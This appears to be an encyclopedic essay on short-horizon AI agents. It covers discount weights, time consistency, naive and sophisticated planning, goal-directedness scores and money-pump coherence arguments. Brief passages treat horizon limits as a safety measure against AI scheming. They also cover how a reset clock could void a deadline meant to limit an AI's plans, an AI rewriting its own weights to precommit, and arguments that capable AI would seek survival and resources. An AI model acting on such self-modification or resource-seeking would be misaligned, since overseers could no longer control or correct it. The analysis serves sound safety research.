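# Short-Horizon AI, Coherent Goals and the Value of Near-Term Selves

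## What a short horizon is, and what the question asks

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent's horizon is how far into the future it cares about what happens. An agent with a one-hour horizon gives weight to what happens in the next hour and none to anything later, however well it can predict later events. Some AI systems are designed this way, and a short horizon has some appeal as a safety measure, since an agent that doesn't care about next year has little reason to scheme about it. It is less clear whether such an agent has coherent goals at all.

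*Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (Krueger, 2019), a blog post by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, asks whether AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable, or whether a designer can build a very capable system that stays limited in some way, such as being short-sighted. In the comments, Krueger described an AI with a horizon of a million years and no other restriction. He suggested that it might be irrational in one respect, because its preferences might not be consistent over time, and still pursue its goals with extreme competence. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, saw nothing irrational in it. Krueger then cut the horizon to 10^-8 seconds, and to zero. Shah replied that an AI with a horizon of zero would never do anything and would be "basically a rock", but that one with a horizon of 10^-8 seconds would still be rational and competently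 goal-directed, only with preferences that Shah found weird. People's preferences can expire too, as when someone wants ice cream in the next half hour but doesn't care much about it after that.

Krueger had two objections. By a horizon of zero Krueger meant "myopic" reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to take whatever action brings the most reward right now, and such systems plainly do things. Shah put this down to an off-by-one error in the counting and accepted the case as rational. Krueger's other objection concerned AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Versions of AIXI with a finite horizon have inconsistent preferences over time, Krueger had gathered from AIXI researchers and their papers, even though they take their whole history into account. (The horizon is a sore point in that theory. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes its choice as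 the model's only significant arbitrariness.)

Shah then realized that Krueger had been discussing a different kind of agent. Shah had imagined an agent with a fixed deadline. It cares about the next five seconds, then after two seconds about the remaining three, and in the end about nothing. Krueger had imagined an agent with a moving window, which at every moment cares about the next five seconds. Shah agreed that the moving window makes an agent both less rational and less competently goal-directed. Much of the dispute had therefore come from using one word for both designs.

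### The vocabulary, with an example

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe a diner who chooses pizza or pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes eating the same food twice in a row. The rewards used here are invented, and each is the value of one evening taken by itself. Pizza is worth 1 on the evening after pasta and 0.8 on the evening after pizza. Pasta is worth 0.7 after pizza and 0.3 after pasta. A policy, such as "alternate" or "always pizza", is a rule that determines what to eat after every possible history of dinners.

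A utility function gives a number to a whole history. The usual way to build one is to add up the rewards, multiplying each by a discount weight that fixes how much that evening counts as seen from now. If r(t) is the reward at time t, and d(k,t) is the weight that the agent at time k puts on time t, then the utility of a history from time k onwards is

d(k,k)·r(k) + d(k,k+1)·r(k+1) + d(k,k+2)·r(k+2) + …

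and where the future is uncertain the agent maximises the expected value of this sum. (Some preferences do not fit the form. Shah's example was a person who wants to win at least one Olympic medal and cares less about further ones, so that the value of a medal depends on what came before.) In the simplest case a horizon of H steps means a weight of 1 on the next H steps, counting the present one, and 0 on everything after.

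Suppose the diner ate pizza last night. With a horizon of one evening, the diner orders pizza, because it is worth 0.8 tonight and pasta is worth 0.7. The same is true every evening after that. With a horizon of two evenings, the diner orders pasta, because pasta followed by pizza is worth 1.7 and pizza twice is worth 1.6. The weights can also be fractional. If tomorrow counts for a fraction w of tonight, and later evenings for nothing, the diner orders pasta when 0.7 + w is greater than 0.8 + 0.8w, or when w is more than one half. In the long run, the diner with the one-evening horizon averages 0.8 an evening and one who alternates averages 0.85, even though the first diner chooses correctly every evening by that evening's weights.

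In the same notation, a horizon of one step is myopic reinforcement learning, and a horizon of zero makes every weight zero. Lattimore and Hutter exclude the zero case by definition, because they require at least one present or future step to have a positive weight. Comparing an agent with no positive weights to a rock is slightly inaccurate, because all its options tie, so it has no more reason to sit still than to do anything else.

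It also shows how a deadline differs from a window. Suppose two diners both ate pasta on Saturday, and on Sunday both give weight only to Sunday and Monday. The best plan for each is pizza on both evenings, which is worth 1.8. One diner is leaving town after dinner on Monday, so on Monday only that evening counts, pizza is still best, and the plan stands. The other diner has a two-evening window, which on Monday includes Tuesday. Pasta on Monday and pizza on Tuesday are now worth 1.7, against 1.6 for pizza on both evenings, so this diner drops Sunday's plan and orders pasta. The diner's information and tastes are the same as on Sunday, and the plan changes only because the weights have moved.

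### Caring, foreseeing and finishing

Here, an agent's horizon concerns what it gives weight to. Researchers also use the word for two other quantities, and a reader who confuses the three meanings will assume a short-horizon agent is less intelligent, or more harmless, than it need be.

How far ahead an agent can foresee is different from how far ahead it cares. Foresight depends on the agent's model of the world and its computing power. A chess program that searches eight moves deep has limited foresight, though many such programs partly compensate by estimating the prospects of the positions where the search stops. Limited foresight and limited concern can produce the same behaviour, and Lattimore and Hutter count game programs that search to a fixed depth among the agents with a constant horizon. The difference shows when the agent gets a faster computer. A program built to win the game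 can use the extra power to look further ahead. An agent that gives no weight to events a month or more away will not act on a forecast of them, however good the forecast. It could know that its current actions will flood a town in six weeks without that affecting its choice.

The other is the length of the tasks that an AI can complete, and most current talk of AI "time horizons" is about this. The best-known figures come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. Testers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of its success rate against human time. The result measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long an agent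 can act on its own. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for the AIs than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Long horizons are also hard to measure because there are too few suitable tasks. METR has warned since May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that measurement is getting harder as the models improve. The models are clearly improving, however. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of research tasks that the company's agents complete on their own rose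 between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

None of these figures directly measures how far ahead an AI cares. An agent that cares only about its next step could finish an eight-hour debugging job if the reward for each step reflected progress on the whole job, and an agent whose utility function covers a thousand years could fail a ten-minute task because it was incompetent. But how long a task an agent can complete does depend on how far ahead it cares when the reward comes only at the end. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one.

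### What "coherent" can mean

"Coherent goals" is just as slippery a phrase. At its most modest it describes an agent's preferences at a single moment. They are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory: the agent can compare any two options, its preferences do not run in a circle, and it treats gambles in an orderly way. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) gives theorems of this kind as the standard justification for modelling an agent's preferences with such a function. Nothing in the axioms fixes how long a stretch of time the outcomes must cover. So the agent with a horizon of 10^-8 seconds can pass, and the diner with the two-evening window passes on Sunday and passes again on Monday. (Whether that diner is open to a money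 pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable and together guarantee a loss, is a further matter.)

A stricter meaning concerns plans. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) calls a policy time-consistent if it agrees with previous plans. Lattimore and Hutter's test for discount weights is that, in every possible environment, the policy that is best by the weights of one moment must also be best by the weights of any later moment. An agent can pass this test and still respond to news, because a policy covers every possible history. A diner who switches to pasta on hearing that the pizzeria has burned down is still following the plan. Fixed deadlines pass the test and moving windows fail it, as *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) also notes, and a theorem determines which other weights pass. Failing the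 test does not always lead to a worse result. The diner who keeps revising the plan ends up alternating, which on these numbers is the better diet. Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious trouble of this kind seems rare in game-playing programs, though in one environment they designed, an agent with a two-step window puts off its reward for ever.

The loosest meaning comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a score. They take a candidate utility function and, for each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, work out the most random behaviour that reaches it. These behaviours serve as models of the system, and they include imperfect pursuit of the goal as well as perfect pursuit.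 The score is how much better the best-fitting model predicts the system's actual behaviour than uniform guessing does. In their example, a mouse must go left or right to get cheese. For the goal of getting cheese, it scores 0 if it moves at random, 0.19 if it heads towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69 if it always does, which is the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

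On this measure the horizon is part of the candidate utility function, and a short-horizon agent can score as well as any other. But Krueger's smallest case, 10^-8 seconds, is a problem, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. In that time light travels about three metres, and a robot's arm has barely begun to move. If an AI's window is that short and its utility function concerns cheese, or anything else in the outside world, then nothing it does can affect the utility it counts, and it scores zero, like the rock. Shah's answer therefore holds only for an agent whose actions take effect inside the window. Shah may well have meant that, but it excludes most machines that work in the physical world.

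Researchers also dispute what such a score measures. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats goals as an optional perspective that an observer may take on a system, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because any score reflects only the fit between a formal model and the system it models. This problem applies to horizons too. If a diner eats pizza every evening, that behaviour fits equally well with caring only about tonight and with caring about every evening to come but not minding repetition. To tell these apart, an observer would need to see choices in which enjoying tonight more makes tomorrow worse, and an AI's ordinary work may contain few choices of this kind.

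A very long horizon also raises a worry. If an advanced agent's utility function covers millions of years, its present and near-term states make up a tiny share of the total and may barely affect what it does. Such an agent might postpone everything good for the sake of something later, or treat each of its near-term selves purely as a means to later selves.

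## Fixed deadlines, moving windows and discount curves

In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed what became the standard model of choice over time, in which the weight on a reward depends only on how far off it is. An agent of this kind applies the same discount curve at every moment, so it cannot become more or less patient with age. Lattimore and Hutter dropped that restriction. In their model, the agent at time k has its own list of weights, d(k,k), d(k,k+1), d(k,k+2) and so on, which need not be related to its list at any other time. The model covers both fixed deadlines and moving windows, and it makes it possible to determine exactly which agents keep to their plans.

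With k as the present and t as the time of the reward, the main cases are:

| Weights | d(k,t) | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving window of H steps | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | No |
| Fixed deadline after step m | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Geometric | γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |
| Power | t^(−β), with β above 1 | Yes |
| Undiscounted | 1 | Yes |

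Geometric weights fall by the same proportion at every step. They suit an agent that has a constant 1 − γ chance of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens after its death. Writing γ^(t−k) instead of γ^t makes no difference, because it multiplies every weight at time k by the same number. Hyperbolic weights fall quickly at first and slowly later. Economists use them to explain why many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. *General Time Consistent Discounting*, the journal version of Lattimore and Hutter's paper (2013), adds the power curve. An agent with these weights looks further ahead as it ages, roughly in proportion to its age.

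### When a plan survives

The central theorem of both papers is that an agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when each later list of weights is a rescaled copy of the first. For each k there must be a positive number α(k) such that

d(k,t) = α(k)·d(1,t) for every t from k onwards.

One half of the proof is that multiplying every weight by the same positive factor multiplies every policy's value by that factor, so it can't change which policy is best.

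For the other half, suppose the agent must choose between a reward of r at one date and a reward of 1 at a later date. It prefers the earlier reward when r is greater than the later date's weight divided by the earlier date's weight. If the weights the agent uses at time k are not a rescaled copy of those it used at time 1, this ratio has changed for some pair of dates. Lattimore and Hutter set r halfway between the old ratio and the new one, so the agent's preference reverses between time 1 and time k.

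Take hyperbolic weights with κ = 1, and rewards due at steps 3 and 4. Seen from step 1 the two weights are 1/3 and 1/4, a ratio of 0.75. Seen from step 3 they are 1 and 1/2, a ratio of 0.5. If r is 0.625, the agent at step 1 plans to hold out for the reward of 1, and at step 3 it takes the 0.625. (Where a weight changes from zero to something positive, there may be no ratio to compare, and the proof needs a separate step. The one-step agent falls under that step.)

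An agent with a fixed deadline is consistent because its weights never change. If the deadline is after step 10, the agent gives steps 4 to 10 a weight of 1 when it reaches step 4, exactly as it did at step 1. It cares about a shorter stretch only because the earlier steps are over. An agent with a two-step window is inconsistent. At step 1 it gives steps 2 and 3 weights of 1 and 0, but at step 2 it gives them weights of 1 and 1, and no single factor turns one pair into the other. The theorem also shows that an agent with any set of weights will be consistent if those weights are attached to calendar dates and never changed.

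Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, used champagne to explain the difference between weighting a future event by its date and by its distance from the present. The weight you put on drinking champagne next September 26 may depend on how far away that day is, or on its being your birthday. Only the weight based on distance has to change as the day approaches. Strotz found that, among discount curves based on distance, only the exponential curve gives people no reason to revise their plans as time passes.

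Strotz's result follows from the theorem. If the curve moves with the agent, then d(2,t+1) = d(1,t), because both are the weight on a reward t − 1 steps away. Consistency requires that d(2,t+1) = α(2)·d(1,t+1), so d(1,t) = α(2)·d(1,t+1). Each step's weight is therefore the previous step's weight divided by the same number, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α(2). The undiscounted case is the limit γ = 1. Strotz worked in continuous time, with a consumer who spreads a fixed stock over a period. In his example, a person who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will stick to that decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years is still the same.

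Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, credits the more general condition, for curves that need not move with the agent, to a 1976 paper by Burness. Lattimore and Hutter proved it in discrete time and for almost any kind of uncertain environment. Tyson also distinguishes three easily confused properties: the agent is time-consistent, its discount curve moves with it, and at any one moment it discounts the whole future at a single rate. An agent with any two of these properties also has the third. Halevy (2015) and Millner and Heal (2018) give the same result for preferences in general, though they use "stationary" to mean discounting at a single rate, while Tyson uses it to mean that the curve moves with the agent.

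An agent that discounts at a single rate can still be time-inconsistent if that rate changes over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can have a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 its discount factor is 0.95 per step, and it prefers the 110. By step 1 the factor is 0.75, and it prefers the 100. An agent with a fixed deadline is consistent, although it has neither of the other two properties. Their absence seems a minor drawback. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none, since a person may reasonably care about having wine on one particular day.

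### A prize that keeps growing

To show how badly an inconsistent agent can do, Lattimore and Hutter offer it a prize that it can take only once. The prize is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and in general t/(t+1) at step t. At each step the agent either takes it or waits, and waiting pays nothing. Lattimore and Hutter work out the two-step window and the geometric agent, and the same arithmetic settles the other cases:

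| Agent | When it takes the prize | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| One-step window | Step 1 | 1/2 |
| Two-step window, naive | Never | 0 |
| Deadline after step 10 | Step 10 | 10/11 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | Step 3 | 3/4 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.1, naive | Step 3 | 3/4 |
| Undiscounted | No best step | Undefined |

The one-step agent compares 1/2 now with nothing now, and takes the 1/2. The two-step agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and so on forever. A longer window doesn't help, because an agent with a flat window of a million steps always plans to take the prize at the far edge, which moves away as fast as the agent approaches. Strotz described the same pattern in a footnote about misers, who save for a planned expense and keep postponing it.

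With a deadline after step 10, the prize is worth most at step 10, and the agent still prefers step 10 when it gets there. Seen from step 1, taking the prize at steps 1 to 4 is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and about 0.583 to the geometric agent. Step 3 is best, and the agent still prefers it on reaching steps 2 and 3. In general, a geometric agent waits at step t if (t+1)² is less than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 it waits twice, and with γ = 0.999 it waits thirty times and gets 31/32.

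The hyperbolic agent fails the theorem's test but does as well as the geometric agent without changing its plan, because an agent that changes its plans in some environments may keep to them in others.

Without discounting, every step is worse than the next one, and never taking the prize is worst of all, so there is no best policy to be consistent about. This case exposed a gap in the 2011 paper, which assumed that the value still to come shrinks to nothing under each policy taken singly. The growing prize satisfies that assumption, because any given policy either takes the prize at some step, leaving nothing further, or never gets anything. The 2013 version requires the value to shrink for all policies at the same rate, which rules this case out. (Undiscounted agents have wider troubles of this kind.)

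Simulated agents show similar behaviour. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) gave an agent 200 steps in which it could collect a reward of 4 at any time, or forgo it for several steps in a row to earn 1,000. Geometric agents always followed their plans, and at nearly every discount rate they earned a total of either 792 or 33,000, depending on how patient they were. One hyperbolic agent planned at every step to take the small reward now and begin the long route at the next step, so it never began and earned 792. This happened at only one of the eleven values of κ tested. The paper also reports that agents with a higher κ were more far-sighted, which is the reverse of what the formula implies, so there is little reason to trust the exact value.

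An agent with power discounting took the small reward for about a hundred steps, then gradually switched to the long route. Lamont and colleagues detected no departure from its plans. Its behaviour changed greatly over its life, as expected of an agent whose horizon grows, but a consistent agent can foresee and endorse such a change from the start.

Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm done by a small inconsistency as the agent's regret, meaning how much the agent at step 1 loses, by its own weights, because it will not keep to its original plan. They prove that the regret cannot exceed the total change in the weights. This total is found by adding up, at each step, how far the weights on the remaining steps have moved since the step before, and stopping once the agent at step 1 has nothing, or only a negligible amount, left to gain. Rounding errors in a geometric curve are therefore harmless,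 and so is a limit on computing power if it is high enough. For example, if γ is 0.9, no single reward exceeds 1, and the agent can look only 50 steps ahead, the regret is at most about 0.05.

That agent also has a moving window, but its weights have faded to about half a percent by the edge. A flat window of any length brings in a new reward at full weight at every step, so lengthening it doesn't bring the agent closer to consistency. The bound is nearly tight, since Lattimore and Hutter construct environments in which the regret almost reaches it.

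### Planning around one's later selves

The agent that never takes the prize is naive. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) defines a naive person as one who believes that future selves will share the present self's preferences, and a sophisticated person as one who knows exactly what those selves will prefer. According to Tyson, the terms apparently go back to the economist Robert Pollak. Tyson adds that Strotz's own analysis of the sophisticated case soon proved defective.

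Strotz described two strategies for people who know that they will change their minds. One is to precommit, by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. For example, Strotz chose to have an academic salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, despite losing the interest that earlier payment would have earned. An AI might precommit by rewriting its own weights. The other strategy is consistent planning, which means rejecting every plan that later selves would abandon and picking the best of the rest.

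Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game with one player for each step. Each player chooses one action and judges the whole sequence of rewards by its own weights. In one example, the first self puts weights of 2, 1 and 2 on steps 1, 2 and 3, and the second self puts 3 on step 2 and 1 on step 3. The first self can take a reward of 4 immediately, worth 8 by its weights, and end the game. Or it can take 1 and leave the second self to choose between 3 at step 2, and 1 at step 2 followed by 3 at step 3. The first self values these two paths at 5 and 9, but the second self values their remaining rewards at 9 and 6, so it will choose the first path. A naive agent takes the 1, expecting a total value of 9, and gets 5, while a sophisticated agent anticipates the second self's choice and takes the 4, worth 8.

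They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no self would gain by departing alone, whatever has happened before. They prove that at least one always exists under the model's conditions. For the growing prize and a two-step window, there are exactly two. If the next self will take the prize, the present self does better to wait, since the prize will be larger and still inside the window. If the next self will wait, the present self should take the prize now, since anything later lies outside the window. So selves that take must alternate with selves that wait. In one equilibrium, the selves at odd steps take the prize, and the agent gets 1/2 at step 1. In the other, the selves at even steps take it, and the agent gets 2/3 at step 2.

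Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose the better equilibrium because it moves first. But all the first self can do is wait, and waiting helps only if the second self then takes the prize, which depends on what the second self expects of the third, and so on. If there were a known last step, one could reason backwards from it. The last self would take the prize, the one before it would wait, and the one before that would take. The agent would then get 2/3 if the last step had an even number and 1/2 if it had an odd number, even if that step were a million steps away. Lattimore and Hutter say that how the selves would settle on an equilibrium is surprisingly understudied, and they count this as another reason to use consistent weights.

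Even so, either equilibrium is better than nothing. For a flat window of any length H, the same reasoning gives H equilibria, in each of which the selves that take the prize come every H steps. The best equilibrium yields H/(H+1). A naive agent therefore gains nothing from a long window here, while a sophisticated one can gain a good deal.

Sophisticated planning is computationally hard, though. For agents whose discount rate changes over time, Gan and colleagues give a method for constructing an equilibrium, but they also prove that deciding whether a given first action belongs to one is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve the problem efficiently in every case. With a constant rate, finding the best policy takes only polynomial time.

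Sophisticated agents sometimes do better than naive ones and sometimes do worse. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026), a paper on control theory, studies an agent that keeps resetting its target to the system's current state. The sophisticated strategy has a strictly lower expected cost than the naive one, by a margin that grows with the penalty parameter. But O'Donoghue and Rabin show that sophistication can make people who give extra weight to the present worse off when the reward for an action is immediate. It helps them when the cost is immediate, because naive people keep putting the action off.

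Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treat is worth 4, 6, 9 or 14 at steps 1 to 4, and that the agent counts any later reward at half its value. At step 3 it will take the 9, since 14 later counts for only 7. A naive agent doesn't foresee this. At steps 1 and 2 it expects to hold out for the 14, so it waits and ends up with 9. A sophisticated agent knows at step 2 that waiting will bring it 9, which counts for only 4.5, so it would take the 6. At step 1 it foresees that choice and takes the 4, since 6 later counts for only 3.

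*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* describes time inconsistency as an artefact of bad planning, because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. That is true of the naive agent, but the sophisticated agent anticipates its actions perfectly. Its selves at different times still conflict because they have different weights, and better prediction cannot remove that conflict.

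### The one-step agent

The one-step agent fails the theorem's test but never reverses a preference. At step 1 its weights on steps 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and 0. At step 2 its weight on step 2 is 1, and it fails the test because no factor turns 0 into 1. But at step 1 it was indifferent between everything it might do from step 2 onwards, so whatever it chooses at step 2 is part of a plan it had already ranked as equal best.

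It fails because Lattimore and Hutter require the whole set of best policies to stay the same. To prove that a weight cannot go from zero to positive, they let the agent choose between a reward of 1 at the relevant date and no reward. The two options tie when the weight is zero but not when it is positive, so the set of best policies changes. A one-step agent is inconsistent only in that it breaks ties. The naive two-step agent reverses a strict preference, which is worse. With the growing prize, it strictly prefers at step 1 to take the prize at step 2 rather than wait longer, but at step 2 it strictly prefers to wait.

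A weaker test separates the two agents: whether a single policy is best at every step by that step's weights. The one-step agent always has such a policy, which is to take the largest immediate reward every time, but the two-step agent facing the growing prize has none. Their regret also differs. The first self of a one-step agent cares only about the first reward and gets the largest one available, so its regret is zero, although the continuity theorem alone would allow a regret of 1.

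The one-step agent is also a geometric discounter with γ set to zero. An agent with γ = 0.001 is fully consistent and usually acts the same way, except that it uses later rewards to break ties. Shah therefore had fairly good reason to accept Krueger's myopic reinforcement learner as rational, and a moving window can cause reversals only once it is two steps long. But although a one-step agent never reverses a preference, it would give up any reward at step 2 for a tiny gain at step 1, which matters for whether a trader could exploit it.

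### A deadline needs a clock

Shah had argued that a goal with a deadline can be an ordinary goal about the state of the world, provided the state includes the current time. Krueger also objected that a designer can't realistically include the time, because an agent has only an impression of the time, formed from past and present observations. Shah answered that the state can likewise include only an impression of whether Alice has won an Olympic medal, so any objection to deadlines on these grounds would also apply to the medal.

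The difficulty does not appear in Lattimore and Hutter's model, because a policy there acts on the complete history, and the history's length gives the time. A full history does not solve the problem with a moving window, in AIXI or elsewhere, because that problem comes from the weights placed on rewards.

An agent with a deadline loses little from ordinary doubt about the time. Suppose the deadline falls after step 10, and at step 9 the agent thinks it is equally likely to be at step 9 or step 10. Taking the growing prize now has an expected value of about 0.90, compared with about 0.45 for waiting, because the deadline may be about to pass. The agent therefore takes the prize a step early and loses less than 0.01.

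A systematically wrong clock is more serious. If something keeps resetting the agent's clock so that it always believes it has ten steps left, the agent acts as if it had a moving ten-step window and never takes the prize. Shah's parallel still holds, since an agent that keeps forgetting Alice's medal will keep trying to win her a first one. But anyone who gave an AI a deadline to limit its plans would have lost that limit, even though the AI's utility function hadn't changed.

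An agent does not need a clock if it weights rewards only by how far off they are. Strotz showed that such an agent is consistent over time only if it discounts geometrically. But a geometric weight never reaches zero, so a large enough event still counts at any distance. A designer who wants a sharp cut-off must therefore rely on the agent's clock, accept changes of plan, or shorten the window to a single step.

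## What coherence arguments require of a goal's time span

Changing plans is not always a mistake, and coherence arguments are meant to show when it is. According to these arguments, an agent whose preferences break certain rules will, in some situation, give up something it values and get nothing in return. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have used them to predict that very capable systems will act as expected-utility maximisers. If the rules also excluded short horizons, that would be a reason to expect such systems to care about the long run.

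### Four axioms and no dates

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses among gambles as if it were maximising expected utility. In plain words, the axioms are:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
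- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it prefers some chance of A to the same chance of B, provided the rest of the gamble is the same in both cases.

An outcome can be anything the agent is able to rank, such as a state of the world next Tuesday or the whole of history. No axiom restricts when outcomes occur or how long they last. Suppose an agent cares only about how long a lamp is lit during the next five seconds, and values each gamble at its expected number of lit seconds. It can compare any two gambles by their expected values, and its preferences cannot form a cycle. It prefers a gamble between five seconds of light and none to a certain three seconds if the chance of five is above 60%, and prefers the certain three seconds if the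 chance is lower. Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, scales both expected values by the same factor and adds the same amount to each, so their order does not change. The agent therefore satisfies all four axioms, even though its goal covers only five seconds.

The agent is indifferent to everything after the fifth second. Completeness allows this because indifference is one way of comparing two options. An agent violates completeness when it has no comparison at all, for example if it wants more money today and more money next year but has no settled rate of exchange between the two. The axiom requires a rate but allows it to be zero.

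The continuity axiom rules out one kind of short-sighted agent, one that compares today's rewards first and considers tomorrow's only to break ties. This agent prefers a reward of 1 today and 1,000 tomorrow to a reward of 1 today alone, and prefers either to nothing. It violates the axiom because it will not exchange the certain 1 for any gamble between the best outcome and nothing, since even a one-in-a-billion risk of nothing lowers its expected reward today. An agent that ignores tomorrow completely does not violate the axiom, because it considers the first two outcomes equally good.

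An agent with a moving window can satisfy all four axioms at every moment, so an argument against it has to be based on a sequence of choices.

### Charging an agent to wait

The usual money pump works on circular preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. This person will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps has the original fruit and less money. The naive two-step agent's preferences are not circular on any one day, but a trader can still money-pump it with the rising prize, which is worth k/(k+1) on day k.

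Suppose the trader charges the agent for each day that it leaves the prize unclaimed, and sets the fee at half of what the agent expects to gain by waiting. The gain from waiting one more day is

(k+1)/(k+2) − k/(k+1) = 1/((k+1)(k+2)).

On day 1 the gain from waiting is 1/6 and the fee is 1/12. The agent pays, because 2/3 tomorrow less 1/12 today is 7/12, which is more than the 1/2 it could take now. On day 2 the gain is 1/12, the fee is 1/24, and the agent pays again. After n days it has paid n/(4(n+2)) in total, which is 1/8 after two days and about 0.21 after ten. The total approaches 1/4, and the agent never takes the prize.

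The agent loses by its own standards, whichever day's weights one uses. On day 1 it cares about days 1 and 2, and over those two days it pays 1/8 and receives nothing, when it could have had 1/2. The same is true on every later day, except that the prize it misses is larger and the fees are smaller. The trader's total income is limited only because the prize is. If the prize rose by 1 every day, the trader could charge 1/2 a day forever. The trader can do this even if the agent knows every prize and fee in advance, because the agent mistakenly believes that it will take the prize tomorrow.

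An agent with a deadline after day 10 pays the same fees for nine days, about 0.20 in all, and takes the prize of 10/11 on the tenth. It ends up with about 0.70, compared with 1/2 for taking the prize immediately. The trader makes money from this agent too, but the agent gets a larger prize in return. Because the agent keeps to its plans, a trader whose offers it foresees can't lead it to an outcome it ranks below another it could have had. It may lose from offers it doesn't foresee, but so may any agent.

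Foresight also protects the two-step agent from the pump. A sophisticated version knows that tomorrow's self will not take the prize if that self expects to take it the day after. Selves that take the prize must alternate with selves that wait, just as they do without fees. The agent therefore either takes 1/2 on day 1 and pays nothing, or pays 1/12 once and takes 2/3 on day 2, so the trader gets at most 1/12.

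But the agent can still do badly. In the equilibrium where it takes the prize on day 1, its selves on days 1 and 2 would both have preferred to take it on day 2. Defenders of money pumps usually assume that the agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its own choices, since otherwise its losses might be due to false beliefs and not to its preferences. False beliefs could explain the naive agent's losses, but the sophisticated agent has none, so its loss comes from the window.

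The one-step agent takes 1/2 on day 1 and pays no fees, but others could easily profit at its expense. On Monday it will sell its right to Tuesday's wage of 1,000 for a penny, and on Tuesday it will buy the right back for 999. It finishes with 1.01, when it could have had 1,000 by keeping the right.

Whether this counts as a money pump depends on what "worse off" means. The agent lost money, but by its Monday weights it gained a penny, and on Tuesday it chose the best option left. No other course would have been better by both days' weights, whereas the naive two-step agent could have done better by every day's weights. The one-step agent risks a pointless loss only when it is indifferent, because it might then give Tuesday's wage away for nothing. A geometric agent with γ = 0.001 would refuse both offers, because 1,000 tomorrow is worth 1 to it today. An agent with a deadline will also sell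 anything beyond the deadline for a penny, but it will never want to buy it back.

### Any behaviour maximises something

These verdicts assume that the agent wants the prize and wants to keep its money. Rohin Shah has argued that without an assumption like this, coherence excludes nothing, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to every other action, where a situation includes everything that has happened so far. Even an agent that only twitches maximises utility perfectly by this measure.

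Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses a money pump to show that preferences that look circular may not be circular once outcomes are distinguished by time. An agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It may value a banana above an apple at time 1, a carrot above a banana at time 2, and an apple above a carrot at time 3. Similarly, an agent that pays 1/12 and then 1/24 to leave a prize alone may simply like paying smaller and smaller fees.

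Shah concluded that coherence does not by itself make an AI goal-directed in the ordinary sense, and the same reasoning applies to long-term goals. Bales points out that expected utility theory yields predictions only after one limits the utility functions an AI might plausibly have. For instance, one might argue that an AI that values every chess game it wins, with no limit on when or where, would try to survive and acquire resources. This argument assumes a goal that covers long periods and large areas and is hard to satisfy. Support for that assumption has to come from something other than coherence, such as the way developers train the system.

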